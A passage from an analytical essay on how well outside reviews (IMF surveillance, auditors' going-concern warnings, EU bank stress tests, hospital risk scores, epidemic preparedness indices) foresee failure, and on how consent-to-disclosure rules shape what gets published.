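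Staff may well be right that the data would have helped. But if they did not know who held the risk, they had no good grounds for saying that securitisation had spread it safely. The missing data should have made them less certain, but they asked for more evidence to conclude that the system was in danger than to conclude that it was safe.

#### Reluctance to contradict powerful members

Large countries own the biggest shares in the IMF and have the most votes. Staff told the evaluators that the United States had not openly pressed them to change their messages, but that some other large rich countries had. One staff member described the final meetings with a government as "negotiation sessions on language". Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace members of a review team, but staff throughout the organisation knew that it happened, which may have led them to censor themselves.

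Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation, gives politics a larger role. He argues in a VoxEU column that American influence shaped how the IMF thought about finance as well as what it could do. He cites the United States' refusal to undergo an FSAP as evidence that it was in charge.

Staff seem to have generally believed what they wrote. With a few exceptions, the evaluators found little difference between the concerns that staff raised in public and in private, and even confidential Board sessions were mostly optimistic. If fear of governments had been the main problem, staff should have been much franker in private. Bossone could still be right, since part of his argument is that American ideas had shaped what staff believed.

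### How often the IMF foresees recessions

The IMF's judgement can be measured from its growth forecasts, because each forecast is for a particular year. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and counts 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The table shows how many of the recessions the IMF foresaw, meaning that it forecast a fall in output.

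| Date of IMF forecast | Recessions foreseen | False alarms | Share of recession forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 6 of 153 (4%) | 14 of 1,153 (1.2%) | 30% |
| October of the year before | 17 of 153 (11%) | 11 of 1,153 (1.0%) | 61% |
| April of the same year | 81 of 153 (53%) | 24 of 1,153 (2.1%) | 77% |
| October of the same year | 113 of 153 (74%) | 27 of 1,153 (2.3%) | 81% |

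In April of the year before, the IMF predicted hardly any of the 153 recessions. In October of the recession year itself, it was still forecasting growth in 40 cases. The early forecasts had some value, since countries for which the IMF predicted a recession were about two and a half times as likely as average to have one, but it made only 20 such predictions.

The IMF did worse in another count. Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) reports that Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting looked at 469 downturns since 1988. The IMF had predicted four of them by the spring of the year before the downturn, and 111, or 24%, by the spring of the same year. Brigden's sample included very small economies such as Nauru, which may be harder to follow.

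Private forecasters did about as badly as the IMF. In April of the year before each recession, their average forecast missed 148 of the 153 recessions, while the IMF missed 147. IMF teams meet ministers and central bankers regularly, but this access doesn't seem to have given them much of an advantage. The difference may be smaller because private forecasters can read the IMF's published views.

Part of the explanation is that forecasters revise their forecasts slowly. They usually lowered them before a recession, but not by enough. They also underestimated booms, by about 1.5 percentage points even in December of the boom year, so they were not simply reluctant to deliver bad news. An and colleagues think this gives some support to the idea that forecasters lack information rather than incentives, but they do not claim to have settled the question.

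These numbers are a partial defence of the IMF, because almost nobody else predicts recessions a year ahead either. But staff did not need to foresee the 2009 recession to recognise the danger in Iceland's banking system, which was almost ten times the size of the country's economy.

### The IMF's reply and reforms

Management and staff broadly endorsed the evaluation's recommendations, according to an IMF press release (2011). In his statement to the Board, Managing Director Dominique Strauss-Kahn called the failure to warn effectively about the crisis "a humbling fact".

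Several reforms had already begun. In September 2010 the Board made the financial stability part of an FSAP mandatory for the world's 25 most important financial sectors. Governments of major financial centres could no longer refuse one, as the United States had done before the crisis. The IMF's *United States* (2010) records that the American government had by then accepted an assessment, which the Board welcomed. However, the new rule dealt with access, which Britain, Ireland and Iceland had all given assessors before their banks got into trouble.

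Other reforms were more likely to improve the IMF's judgement. It added rich countries to the Vulnerability Exercise and started an Early Warning Exercise to look for severe global risks. It began reporting on how trouble in one large economy could spread to others, and set up a research unit on the links between finance and the wider economy. Other departments could now comment on a short policy note before a country team had settled its views, instead of on a nearly finished document.

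The evaluators' background paper on the United States also proposed better tables of vulnerabilities in Article IV reports. Such a table would need to give each risk a probability and a likely cost to be better than the "laundry list" that officials had complained about.

The main disagreement was over false alarms. The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasising risks in the most important economies. Staff replied that this could encourage them to list every risk as a formality, and some Board members feared that more false alarms would damage the IMF's credibility.

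The IMF's recession forecasts suggest that it could reasonably have warned more often. In forecasts made in April of the year before, it missed 147 recessions and raised only 14 false alarms. If it had predicted five times as many recessions and still been right 30% of the time, it would have foreseen 30 recessions instead of 6, with 70 false alarms in 1,153 years without a recession. This calculation is optimistic, because the extra predictions would probably have been less accurate. But the false alarms would have done little harm if governments had responded only by examining their banks more closely.

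Progress was fairly slow. The IMF's 2011 review of its own surveillance still found room for improvement in five areas, including risk assessment and financial stability. The Board did not discuss a plan for carrying out the evaluation's recommendations until May 2012 (IMF 2012).

The IMF's forecasts did improve somewhat. In April of the recession year, it missed 44 of the 70 recessions that An and colleagues classify as before the Great Recession (the global downturn that accompanied the financial crisis), but only 28 of the 83 later ones. However, the later group appears to include the recessions of 2009, many of which were obvious by that April. Forecasts made in April of the year before a recession, which would have given governments more time to act, barely improved. They missed all 70 recessions in the first group and 77 of the 83 in the second.

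## How well review verdicts predict failure: auditors, stress tests, hospitals and epidemics

A growth forecast is easy to check against actual output. Most reviewers instead condense their findings into a grade, a score or a pass. Such a verdict can fail to predict trouble because the reviewers misunderstood the institution, or because they understood it but obscured the important finding when they combined it with the others.

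### Turning findings into a verdict

The simplest way to combine findings is to average them. From 2013 the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, gave each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) a risk score based on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and staff flu vaccinations. It gave a trust 0 points on an indicator if there was no evidence of risk, 1 for a risk and 2 for an elevated risk, then added up the points and divided by the highest possible total (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016, *Intelligent Monitoring*).

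A trust with the worst mark for deaths and a perfect mark on the other 149 indicators would get 2 points out of a possible 300, or 0.7%. The regulator's lowest risk band went up to 2.5%, so on paper this trust would be among the safest in England. It would need 11 of the worst marks to reach the highest band, which started at 7%.

Averaging indicators makes sense when strengths compensate for weaknesses, but vaccinating every nurse against flu doesn't make up for a dangerous operating theatre. Reviewers could instead base the verdict on the worst finding, but with many indicators most trusts would fail. If each of 150 indicators had a 1% chance of wrongly showing an elevated risk, 78% of sound trusts would have at least one false alarm. A sensible compromise is to fail a trust if it does badly on any of a few critical indicators and average the rest, but reviewers would need to know beforehand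 which weaknesses can cause failure on their own.

A pass mark discards still more information, because an institution that barely passes gets the same verdict as one that passes easily. It also lets managers see how much is enough. In Gujarat, auditors' pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit, and European banks did something similar, though more honestly, before a 2011 stress test.

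### Auditors' warnings about companies

Auditors who check a company's yearly accounts add a going-concern warning if they seriously doubt that it can keep operating, usually over the next year. Researchers can test this verdict more easily than most, because it concerns one company, one outcome and a fixed period.

About 40–50% of American companies that have filed for bankruptcy since 1988 had no such warning in their last audit, according to a passage quoted by the American Bankruptcy Institute, so the detection rate is about 50–60%. Ryu and Clifton's *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting* mentions many earlier studies with lower rates, in which more than half of bankrupt firms had received a clean opinion a year beforehand.

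A 2013 research review by Carson and colleagues found that roughly 80–90% of warned companies did not fail in the following year. A company can last a long time if someone keeps funding it. The American Bankruptcy Institute gives the example of Bridgetech, which had accumulated $58 million in losses and had never earned any revenue. It changed its name to Global Seafood Holdings and was still operating on private money at the end of 2014, still without revenue.

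As with flagged banks, auditors' warnings are still informative. If 1% of companies go bankrupt in a year, auditors warn about 55% of those companies, and 15% of all companies with a warning go bankrupt, then a company with a warning is about 32 times as likely to go bankrupt as one without.

Auditors' willingness to warn also depends on what a mistake would cost them. A 1995 American law made it harder to sue them. A study of 383 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998, reported in the Journal of Accountancy, found that auditors were less likely to have warned after the law than before it, allowing for differences in the companies' size and financial health. The drop was concentrated among companies with milder financial problems, where auditors had more discretion.

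Extra warnings help only if auditors give them to the right companies. *There's No Place Like Home* looked at auditors outside the four largest firms. Those in states where first-time warnings had been common the previous year were up to 6% more likely to issue one themselves, and local economic conditions did not seem to explain the difference. These auditors raised more false alarms without catching more failures. Auditors who lower their threshold for warning should normally catch at least a few more failures, so the extra warnings probably reflected local habit more than information about the companies.

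Using data from 1996 to 2015, *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* (Gutiérrez Caro, 2020) initially found no difference in predictive power between auditors' warnings alone and a simple statistical model that included financial ratios. But adding the warnings to a model that already used ratios and market data increased the number of defaults it predicted by 4.4%, without more false alarms. Auditors therefore seem to have some information that the ratios and market data don't capture, though not a great deal.

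### European stress tests

Bank stress tests assume a particular shock, so a bank can pass and then collapse because of a different one. European supervisors ran such tests in 2010 and 2011, when investors worried that the governments of Greece and other countries might not repay their debts.

*Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise*, published in July 2010 by CEBS, a committee of European supervisors, covers 91 banks holding 65% of the EU's banking assets. The supervisors tested the banks against a hypothetical second recession and a fall in government bond prices. To pass, a bank had to finish with capital worth at least 6% of its assets, weighted by their supposed risk. Seven banks failed, with a combined capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion.

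Two big Irish banks passed the EU-wide stress tests, Bank of Ireland with 7.1% and Allied Irish Banks with 6.5%, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests* adds that Allied Irish's result assumed it would raise €7.4 billion of capital by the end of the year, so the result included capital the bank only planned to raise. Four months later Ireland asked the EU and the IMF for a rescue. Two Irish banks that had passed needed large amounts of extra capital, most of which came from the Irish government, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011).

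CEBS left a government default out of its scenarios. It assumed that government bonds would lose value, by 12.8% for Irish bonds and 23.1% for Greek ones, but applied these losses only to bonds that banks held for trading. Banks held far more in their banking books, mostly bonds they intended to keep until the government repaid them. A fall in the market price does little harm to a bank that can wait for repayment, but a default would harm it.

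The European Banking Authority took over in 2011 and set a pass mark of 5%, using a stricter definition of capital. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) gives results for 90 banks. Eight failed, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion. Twenty would have failed on the capital they had at the end of 2010, but the authority let banks count new capital and restructuring plans up to the end of April 2011.

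The European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* lists each bank with and without these measures, and shows the effect of the pass mark. Of the 12 banks that passed only because of the measures, seven finished between 5.3% and 5.6%. Two of those seven, Bankia in Spain and NLB in Slovenia, later needed government money. The test did some good, since banks raised about €50 billion in those four months, but many of the weaker ones raised only slightly more than they needed to pass.

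The most embarrassing case was Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that finished with 10.4%, more than double the pass mark. According to the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, this placed it 13th of the 91 banks tested. The authority published its results on 15 July 2011, and on 10 October Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to restructure Dexia and guarantee up to €90 billion of its funding. Dexia had relied heavily on short-term borrowing that lenders became unwilling to renew. Neither the 2010 nor the 2011 test examined whether banks could survive a loss of funding.

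The European Commission defended the stress test by saying that government debt markets had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a weak defence, because a stress test is meant to show what happens if conditions deteriorate. City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that Andrea Enria, chairman of the European Banking Authority, admitted to a committee of the European Parliament that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt.

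The omission was deliberate. The authority explained in its report that its scenario was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. It also warned that a worse debt crisis could make it harder for banks to borrow. So the reviewers saw the danger, but testing for it would have meant planning for a default that their governments had promised to prevent.

The test also depended on figures that the banks calculated themselves. National supervisors checked them first, and then a team of 15 at the authority reviewed 91 banks within a four-month exercise. The test did not assess the quality of the banks' loans. Bankia passed with 5.4%, but later restated its 2011 result from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion.

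#### A simpler measure

Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing macroprudential stress tests*, compared the official results with a measure built from public data. It estimates how much capital a bank would need to raise in a crisis in which the stock market fell by 40% in six months. If D is the bank's debt, M the market value of its shares, L the fraction of that value it would lose in the crisis and k the capital it should hold as a share of its total assets, the shortfall is

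kD − (1 − k)(1 − L)M.

A bank with €500 billion of debt and shares worth €5 billion would have €2 billion of capital left if a crisis cut the value of its shares by 60%. With k at 5.5%, the level used for European banks, it would need €27.6 billion, so it would be short by €25.6 billion.

This measure ranked banks' need for capital better than the official tests did, judging by what happened in the debt crisis. Acharya and colleagues traced the problem to the last step of the official calculation, in which supervisors turned their findings into a verdict on each bank. The tests' projected losses, relative to each bank's capital, ranked the banks fairly well. But supervisors judged each bank by its capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, and the weights had little to do with how risky the banks proved to be. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* shows that Dexia was in the lowest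 quarter of banks by official risk weight and the highest quarter by the market's assessment. The weights also gave banks an incentive to concentrate on assets with low weights.

The comparison has some limits because Acharya and Engle helped develop the rival measure, and because it used share prices from the end of June 2011, when investors were already worried. A measure based on share prices may be less useful in a boom, when investors are as confident as the supervisors.

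Later stress tests were better. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, found a way to check a test even though its hypothetical recession never happens. They used banks' projected losses under the 2014 scenarios to estimate each bank's sensitivity to growth, inflation and unemployment, then put in the actual figures for the following years and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The predictions were informative and, on average, neither too high nor too low. The 2011 test performed less well. There was also some evidence that banks' sensitivity was underestimated in countries with already fragile banking systems, where an accurate warning would have been most useful.

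Banks can also learn to handle a repeated test. Niepmann and Stebunovs, in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the 2014 and 2016 tests and found that banks' changes to their own models reduced projected losses most at the banks where new scenarios and changes in what they owned would have raised them most. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test had excluded certain risky banks and had not set a minimum scenario severity for every country.

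### Hospitals

Griffiths and colleagues tested the English risk scores against what inspectors later found. They matched 103 inspections of 90 hospital trusts, carried out between October 2013 and September 2015, with each trust's latest score before the visit. Large specialist teams rated the trusts "outstanding", "good", "requires improvement" or "inadequate". The table groups the three highest risk bands as high risk and the two worst ratings as "poor".

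| Risk score before the visit | Trusts rated poor | Trusts rated good or outstanding | Share rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 39 | 11 | 78% |
| Low risk | 43 | 10 | 81% |

The score identified 48% of the poor trusts and wrongly flagged 52% of the sound ones, so it did no better than chance. It was right in 49 of the 103 cases, while predicting that every trust was poor would have been right in 82.

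The score did a little better at finding the worst trusts. Its highest risk band included 6 of the 13 trusts that inspectors rated inadequate and 21 of the other 90. Trusts in that band were therefore more than twice as likely as the others to be inadequate, but with so few cases this could be chance. The regulator had planned to rely more on statistical monitoring in choosing which hospitals to inspect. On this evidence, it would have delayed visits to more than half of the inadequate trusts.

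The study can't show whether the scores or the inspectors were wrong, because it compares them with each other and does not measure harm to patients. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the indicators, which mostly described whole trusts, may have missed small areas of poor care that inspectors found on the wards. Giving the indicators equal weight may also have obscured the better ones. The regulator has since replaced the tool, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*.

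American hospitals that treat Medicare patients can either pay a private body such as the Joint Commission to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them. In a 2018 BMJ study, Lam and colleagues used the records of more than four million older patients to compare patient outcomes at about 3,300 accredited hospitals with those at about 1,100 hospitals that state agencies had inspected.

Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, a difference that was not statistically significant by the researchers' strict test. For six types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Slightly fewer medical patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted (22.4% compared with 23.2%), but patients rated their experience slightly better at state-inspected hospitals.

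This result shows that a patient learns very little from an accreditation certificate. Almost every hospital that seeks accreditation gets it, so the certificate can't be used to distinguish dangerous hospitals from safe ones. The result doesn't show that inspections are useless, because outsiders had inspected both groups.

### Epidemics

Two well-known scores rate countries' readiness for epidemics. For the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review organised by the World Health Organization (WHO), outside experts visit a country and score its abilities, such as laboratory testing, from 1 to 5. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 emerged, scored 195 countries from public information. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain ranked second, but both then suffered very high death tolls from COVID-19.

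In 2020, Haider and colleagues compared the two scores with COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July of that year. The scores were closely correlated (0.82), but countries with higher scores had, if anything, more deaths. When the researchers took other factors into account, the share of people aged 65 or over helped predict a country's deaths, but neither preparedness score did.

Such early comparisons were biased against the scores. Countries with good laboratories and reliable death records score well, but they also record a larger share of their deaths. If two countries each lose 2,000 people per million, and the better prepared one records 90% of these deaths while the other records 20%, the better prepared country will appear to have 4.5 times the death rate. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich and therefore have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to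 old people.

Later researchers tried to correct for both problems and reached different answers. A 2022 study of 177 countries in The Lancet adjusted infection and fatality rates for factors such as age. It found no meaningful association between these rates and preparedness scores, but greater trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, and found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower death rates. However, this result disappeared when they used the WHO's or The Economist's estimates instead. One of Ledesma's colleagues, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to create the index.

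The early claim that preparation made things worse is therefore probably wrong, but nobody has firmly established that higher scores predicted fewer deaths. Both sets of scores mostly measure what a country is able to do, and a government can have excellent laboratories and still act too late. Averaging may also have hidden part of the problem, because the United States came first overall despite ranking near the bottom for access to healthcare. COVID-19 was also only one pandemic, and the scores might predict outcomes better in an Ebola outbreak, where control depends more on quickly finding and isolating the sick.

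### Comparing the records

The table shows the four fields side by side, with two rows for hospitals. It can't be used to rank them because failure means such different things in each field.

| Verdict | Evidence | Failures flagged beforehand | False alarms | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' going-concern warnings | American bankruptcies since 1988 | About 50–60% | 80–90% of warned companies survive the next year | Model with financial ratios does about as well |
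| EU bank stress test, 2011 | 90 banks | No full count; at least five later rescues missed | Not measured | Market measure ranks banks better |
| English hospital risk scores | 103 inspections | 48% of poor trusts; 46% of inadequate ones | 52% of sound trusts; 23% of those not inadequate | Predicting "poor" every time is right more often |
| American hospital accreditation | About 4,400 hospitals | Not measured; death rates nearly equal | Not measured | Not tested |
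| Epidemic preparedness scores | Up to 195 countries, one pandemic | No agreed link with deaths | Not measured | Age of the population predicts deaths better |

Auditors have the best record of the reviewers in this section, though it falls well short of the record of American bank examiners, whose ratings catch about 75% of failures a year ahead with very few false alarms. Both groups judge one institution at a time, have seen many others fail, and try to predict something close to what researchers later count. For example, auditors warn that a company may not survive, and researchers check whether it did. Epidemic preparedness scores measure laboratories and plans, but researchers compare them with deaths, which also depend on politics, the population's age and luck.

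The more predictive verdicts also make it harder for strengths elsewhere to offset a serious finding. An auditor who thinks a company will run out of cash can't offset that with the company's excellent record-keeping. The English hospital regulator's formula allowed this kind of offsetting, and the stress tests let a low risk weight make up for a dangerous dependence on short-term loans.

Simple models match the reviewers where there are many past failures to learn from and the warning signs appear in public figures, as with companies and banks. The English hospital risk score was also simple, but it failed. Its designers had chosen the indicators through consultation and weighted them equally, whereas the successful forecasts of bank failure came from models fitted to banks that had failed. Griffiths and colleagues proposed a similar approach for hospitals, searching past inspections for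 the combination of indicators that best predicted the results. If no combination worked, they thought it might be better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, or to choose trusts at random, than to use a poor formula to decide which ones could wait.

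## Publication by consent: what gets out and what silence means

Even an accurate review can warn depositors, patients or neighbouring countries only if they can read it. Many reviewers may publish only if the reviewed party agrees, a rule called consent to disclosure. Institutions with the worst reports have the most reason to refuse, so published reports may give too favourable a picture. How much this misleads people depends partly on whether anyone tells them about the refusals.

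### Who can stop publication

The IMF's founding agreement requires it to get a member country's consent before publishing its Board's views on that country. The Fund describes publication as "voluntary but presumed". The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* treats a government that has said nothing by the end of the Board's discussion as having consented. The government can ask for 14 days to decide and then for another 14, but if it still hasn't objected by then, the IMF publishes. This default doesn't apply to 27 members, including Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which have told the IMF to publish only with their explicit consent.

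The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, gives countries no such veto. Teams from other countries carry out its mutual evaluations, and FATF publishes all of them. Under its procedures for the current round, a country that blocks timely publication enters a pool for closer scrutiny, and FATF may eventually name it publicly as having weak controls. Countries whose financial sectors hold less than $5 billion usually stay in the pool without active review, so the threat is weaker for them.

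Governments have more influence over the text of a FATF report than over an IMF one. IMF staff may not show governments their draft reports or negotiate over them, whereas FATF's assessors send the country two drafts and meet its officials to discuss disagreements. The assessors still decide what to propose. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that the other members can overrule them only by consensus, and the assessed country has no vote. However, a government can refuse to let the IMF publish its report, which it can't do with FATF.

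The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends safety teams to nuclear plants at the host government's invitation. It publishes each report 90 days after the government receives it, unless the government asks to keep it restricted. Plant operators also review each other through the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Those reports stay confidential so that operators can admit weaknesses to people who run similar plants. The WHO needs the host country's permission to share the final report of a Joint External Evaluation, which assesses epidemic readiness, although it has published most of these reports.

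| Review | If the reviewed party does nothing | Can it stop publication? | Usual time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF country reports | The IMF publishes, except for 27 members | Yes | Two weeks after the Board's discussion |
| FATF mutual evaluations | FATF publishes | No | Within six weeks of adoption |
| IAEA missions to nuclear plants | The IAEA publishes | Yes | 90 days after the government receives the report |
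| Joint External Evaluations | The report stays private | Yes | Not fixed |
| Reviews among nuclear operators | The report stays private | It has no need to | Never |

The times in the last column leave out the months that reviewers spend writing. FATF's timetable allows 28 weeks between the visit and the meeting that adopts the report, so the public waits about eight months in total. The IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022) sets a norm of 65 days between the end of the discussions and the Board meeting, or 90 for the poorest members, so the total wait is usually about 11 weeks. In the delay-time model, if weaknesses take two years on average to cause harm, 28% of those found during a FATF visit would cause harm before the report was published, compared with 10% for the IMF. The delay mainly affects people outside government, because governments hear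 the findings much earlier.

### How often governments refuse

Countries often used to refuse to let the IMF publish its Article IV reports on them. The IMF published 83% of these reports in 2007, and about 20 countries still opposed publication, including Brazil, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, according to *IMF Making Little Progress on Release of Article IV Reports* (2008). *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (Mandel, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2023 figure at 96%, or 98% including reports connected with IMF loans. Rich countries published all of theirs. Bahrain, Djibouti, El Salvador, Panama and Zimbabwe each withheld at least one report.

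The FSAP reports on banks and financial markets, which are closer to the early warning an investor would want, are published less often. The IMF published 73% of them in 2009–12 and 86% in 2014–22. There are only 4 to 16 of these reports a year, so a single refusal noticeably changes the annual figure.

The IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* examined why governments refused publication. Of 1,628 country papers that the Board considered between 2014 and 2022, 65 remained unpublished. The IMF had rejected a request to delete material in only three of the 65 cases. For most of the unpublished papers, the government had either asked for no changes or received every change it asked for. The review suggests that political sensitivities may have played a role.

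A slow decision can do almost as much damage as a refusal. The average wait between the Board's discussion and publication fell from 33 days in 2009–12 to 14 days in 2023, when it was 6 days for rich countries and 16 for the rest. But four reports from 2023 took more than 150 days, and Türkiye's took the longest, at 212. About 90% of the papers from 2018–22 that were more than four weeks late had no outstanding requests for changes, so the IMF was probably just waiting for permission. Until the Board reformed the rules in November 2024, a government that asked for more time had no firm deadline.

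### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that implies consent rules should do little harm. If people know that an institution has a report and could publish it, they will treat silence as a bad sign, which gives nearly every institution a reason to publish.

Suppose reviewers grade banks from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and a fifth of the banks get each grade. A bank can publish its grade or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If every bank kept quiet, depositors would assume that each was a 3, the average. Banks with a 4 or 5 would therefore gain by publishing. Depositors would then know that the silent banks had grades of 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so banks with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average among silent banks to 1.5, so banks with a 2 would also publish. Only banks with a 1 would have nothing to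 gain by publishing, and depositors could infer their grade from their silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. It requires that publishing costs little, that nobody can fake a report, that readers are suspicious enough of silence, and that they know who has a report to publish. Real readers may not be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. The guessers overestimated the withheld numbers, so the first player gained by withholding low ones.

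The IMF does well on the last condition. Every member has to hold consultations, usually every year, so outsiders know roughly when to expect a report. If a government objects to publication, the IMF issues a short factual statement that the Board has considered the report and the member does not intend to publish it. A government can't quietly avoid the review itself either, because every six months the IMF publishes a list of members whose consultations are more than 18 months overdue. One issue of this list also covers overdue mandatory assessments of financial stability (IMF, 2025).

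A publication rate of 98% is what we would expect from Grossman and Milgrom's argument, but it isn't strong evidence for it, since governments may also publish from habit or because their neighbours do.

Five countries (Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Brunei, Oman and Turkmenistan) accounted for 27 of the 65 unpublished papers, according to the IMF. Another 24 countries withheld exactly one paper in nine years. A government that routinely withholds its reports probably does so whatever they contain, so outsiders learn little from one more refusal. Investors have better reason to suspect that a report is unfavourable when the government withholding it normally publishes.

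### When nobody knows who was reviewed

Unravelling can stop early if outsiders don't know whether an institution has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye showed this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) for company managers who may or may not have received news about their firm's value. Managers with bad news can keep quiet and let investors suppose they have heard nothing.

Suppose reviewers examine 100 institutions and find a serious problem at 20 of them. Of the 80 sound institutions, 76 (95%) agree to publish their reports, compared with 8 (40%) of the 20 with a problem. If outsiders know who was reviewed, they can see which 16 institutions didn't publish. Twelve of these have a serious problem, so the chance that an institution that didn't publish has one is 75%.

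Now suppose another 100 institutions have never been reviewed, 20 of them also have a serious problem, and outsiders can't tell them apart from reviewed institutions that didn't publish. Of the 116 institutions without a published report, 32 have a problem. That is about 28%, compared with 20% of all the institutions, so silence is now a very weak warning.

An institution that withdraws from a review the public never knew about looks to outsiders like one of the 100 that never had a review. If the reviewers published only the names of the 16 refusers, outsiders would raise their estimate for those institutions from 28% to 75% and lower it for the others to 20%.

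Consent rates would probably change too. An institution with a moderately bad report may prefer to publish it if refusing would lead people to see a 75% chance of a serious problem, but may prefer to refuse if that would raise their estimate only to 28%.

Dye's argument can be turned into a formula for how many would refuse. Let reviewers give scores that are spread evenly from 0 to 100, let a share p of institutions have no review, and let people assume that a silent institution has the average score of all silent ones. An institution with a score of 100u is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet when

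u = (p/2 + (1 − p)u²/2) / (p + (1 − p)u).

The right-hand side is the average score of the silent institutions, divided by 100. It combines institutions without a review, which average one half, with those that scored below u, which average u/2. Solving for u gives √p / (1 + √p). If half of the institutions have had no review, every reviewed institution that scores below 41 stays silent. The threshold falls to 24 if one in ten has had no review, and to 9 if one in a hundred has had none. Even a little doubt about which institutions were reviewed therefore lets many of the worst ones hide their scores.

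Naming institutions that refuse to publish puts undeserved suspicion on the sound ones, which are 4 of the 16 silent institutions in the example. A sound institution can clear its name by publishing, but this may be hard if the report contains trade secrets or details that would help a burglar. A reviewer who names refusers therefore needs a way to let them publish without such details.

### Whether publicity makes reviews less frank

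The main argument for confidentiality is that people are more open in private. A bank manager who expects to read her words in a newspaper may not mention her worries about the property loans. Reviewers may also soften a finding they know will embarrass their hosts. The IMF acknowledges this conflict when it describes itself as both a trusted adviser, which needs some secrecy in its conversations with governments, and a global watchdog, which has to be candid in public.

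Publicity can still be worthwhile if it gets more problems fixed. Suppose confidential reviews find 80% of weaknesses and managers fix half of those, so 40% of all weaknesses get fixed. If public reviews find only 60%, they still lead to more fixes as long as managers fix more than two thirds of the weaknesses found.

For its 2024 review, the IMF surveyed the leaders of its country teams and the directors on its Board. Of the 109 team leaders who replied, 74% said neither governments nor directors' offices had pressed them to water down their reports. But 48% said a subject's sensitivity could limit their candour, and 47% said the same of the need to stay on good terms with the government. Among the directors, 37% thought a government's refusal to consent could put pressure on staff to soften their messages.

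About 99% of the member-government officials who responded agreed that the rules adequately protect the staff's candour, yet 48% thought political sensitivities might have made reports less candid. Only 39% of those the IMF approached replied, and none of the surveys compared published reports with what staff would have written in private.

The run-up to the 2008 crisis is a better comparison, because the IMF's staff were about as reassuring in private as in public. But they mostly believed that all was well, so this is little evidence of how frank they would be in public if they thought a crisis was coming.

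A 1989 law made American bank supervisors disclose their enforcement orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that supervisors then issued more orders and intervened sooner. Supervisors also relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble, and their orders contained more boilerplate. Disclosure therefore seems to have made supervisors more willing to act but made their orders less informative.

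The same law made many other changes to bank regulation, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. But the effects were stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that public attention was part of the cause. Uninsured deposits also fell at banks with orders against them, and failing banks failed faster. That is welcome if a bank is insolvent, but not if the order was a false alarm.

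### Publishing part of a review

Most reviewers who need consent settle for something between full publication and secrecy. The IMF limits what a government can remove to two main kinds of material. One is information likely to disturb markets, such as the outlook for the exchange rate or doubts about whether the government can pay its debts. The other is the details of an unannounced policy that the government couldn't carry out if people knew about it in advance. The IMF explicitly rules out political embarrassment as a reason. About 12% of the country papers published in 2014–22 had deletions, and the IMF approved 64% of the deletions governments requested.

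These limits prevent a government from rewriting a report it dislikes, but the first still allows the deletion of much of what an early warning would contain. A passage qualifies only if it is specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive reaction. In 2023 the IMF rejected about one in eight deletion requests, and 64% of those rejections were because the passage was too general to upset markets. The IMF may therefore delete a sentence about which banks are short of cash but would keep one about "rising financial risks".

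Deletions were also more common when readers most needed the information. In 2009–12, just after the financial crisis, 12% of country papers had deletions about the financial sector, compared with 5% in 2014–22. Since 2022 the IMF has also had to remove some results of its model for judging whether a government's debt is sustainable. Counting these compulsory deletions, 38% of the country reports published in 2023 had something deleted.

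The cuts do less harm because the IMF's Board sees the full version first. Its members can question the government about a weakness that the public will never read about. Having a reader with full access matters more when the cuts are extensive, as when Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence in METR's assessment. But a confidential version is useful only if its readers can act on the problem, and the Board also had full access to the optimistic reports of 2006.

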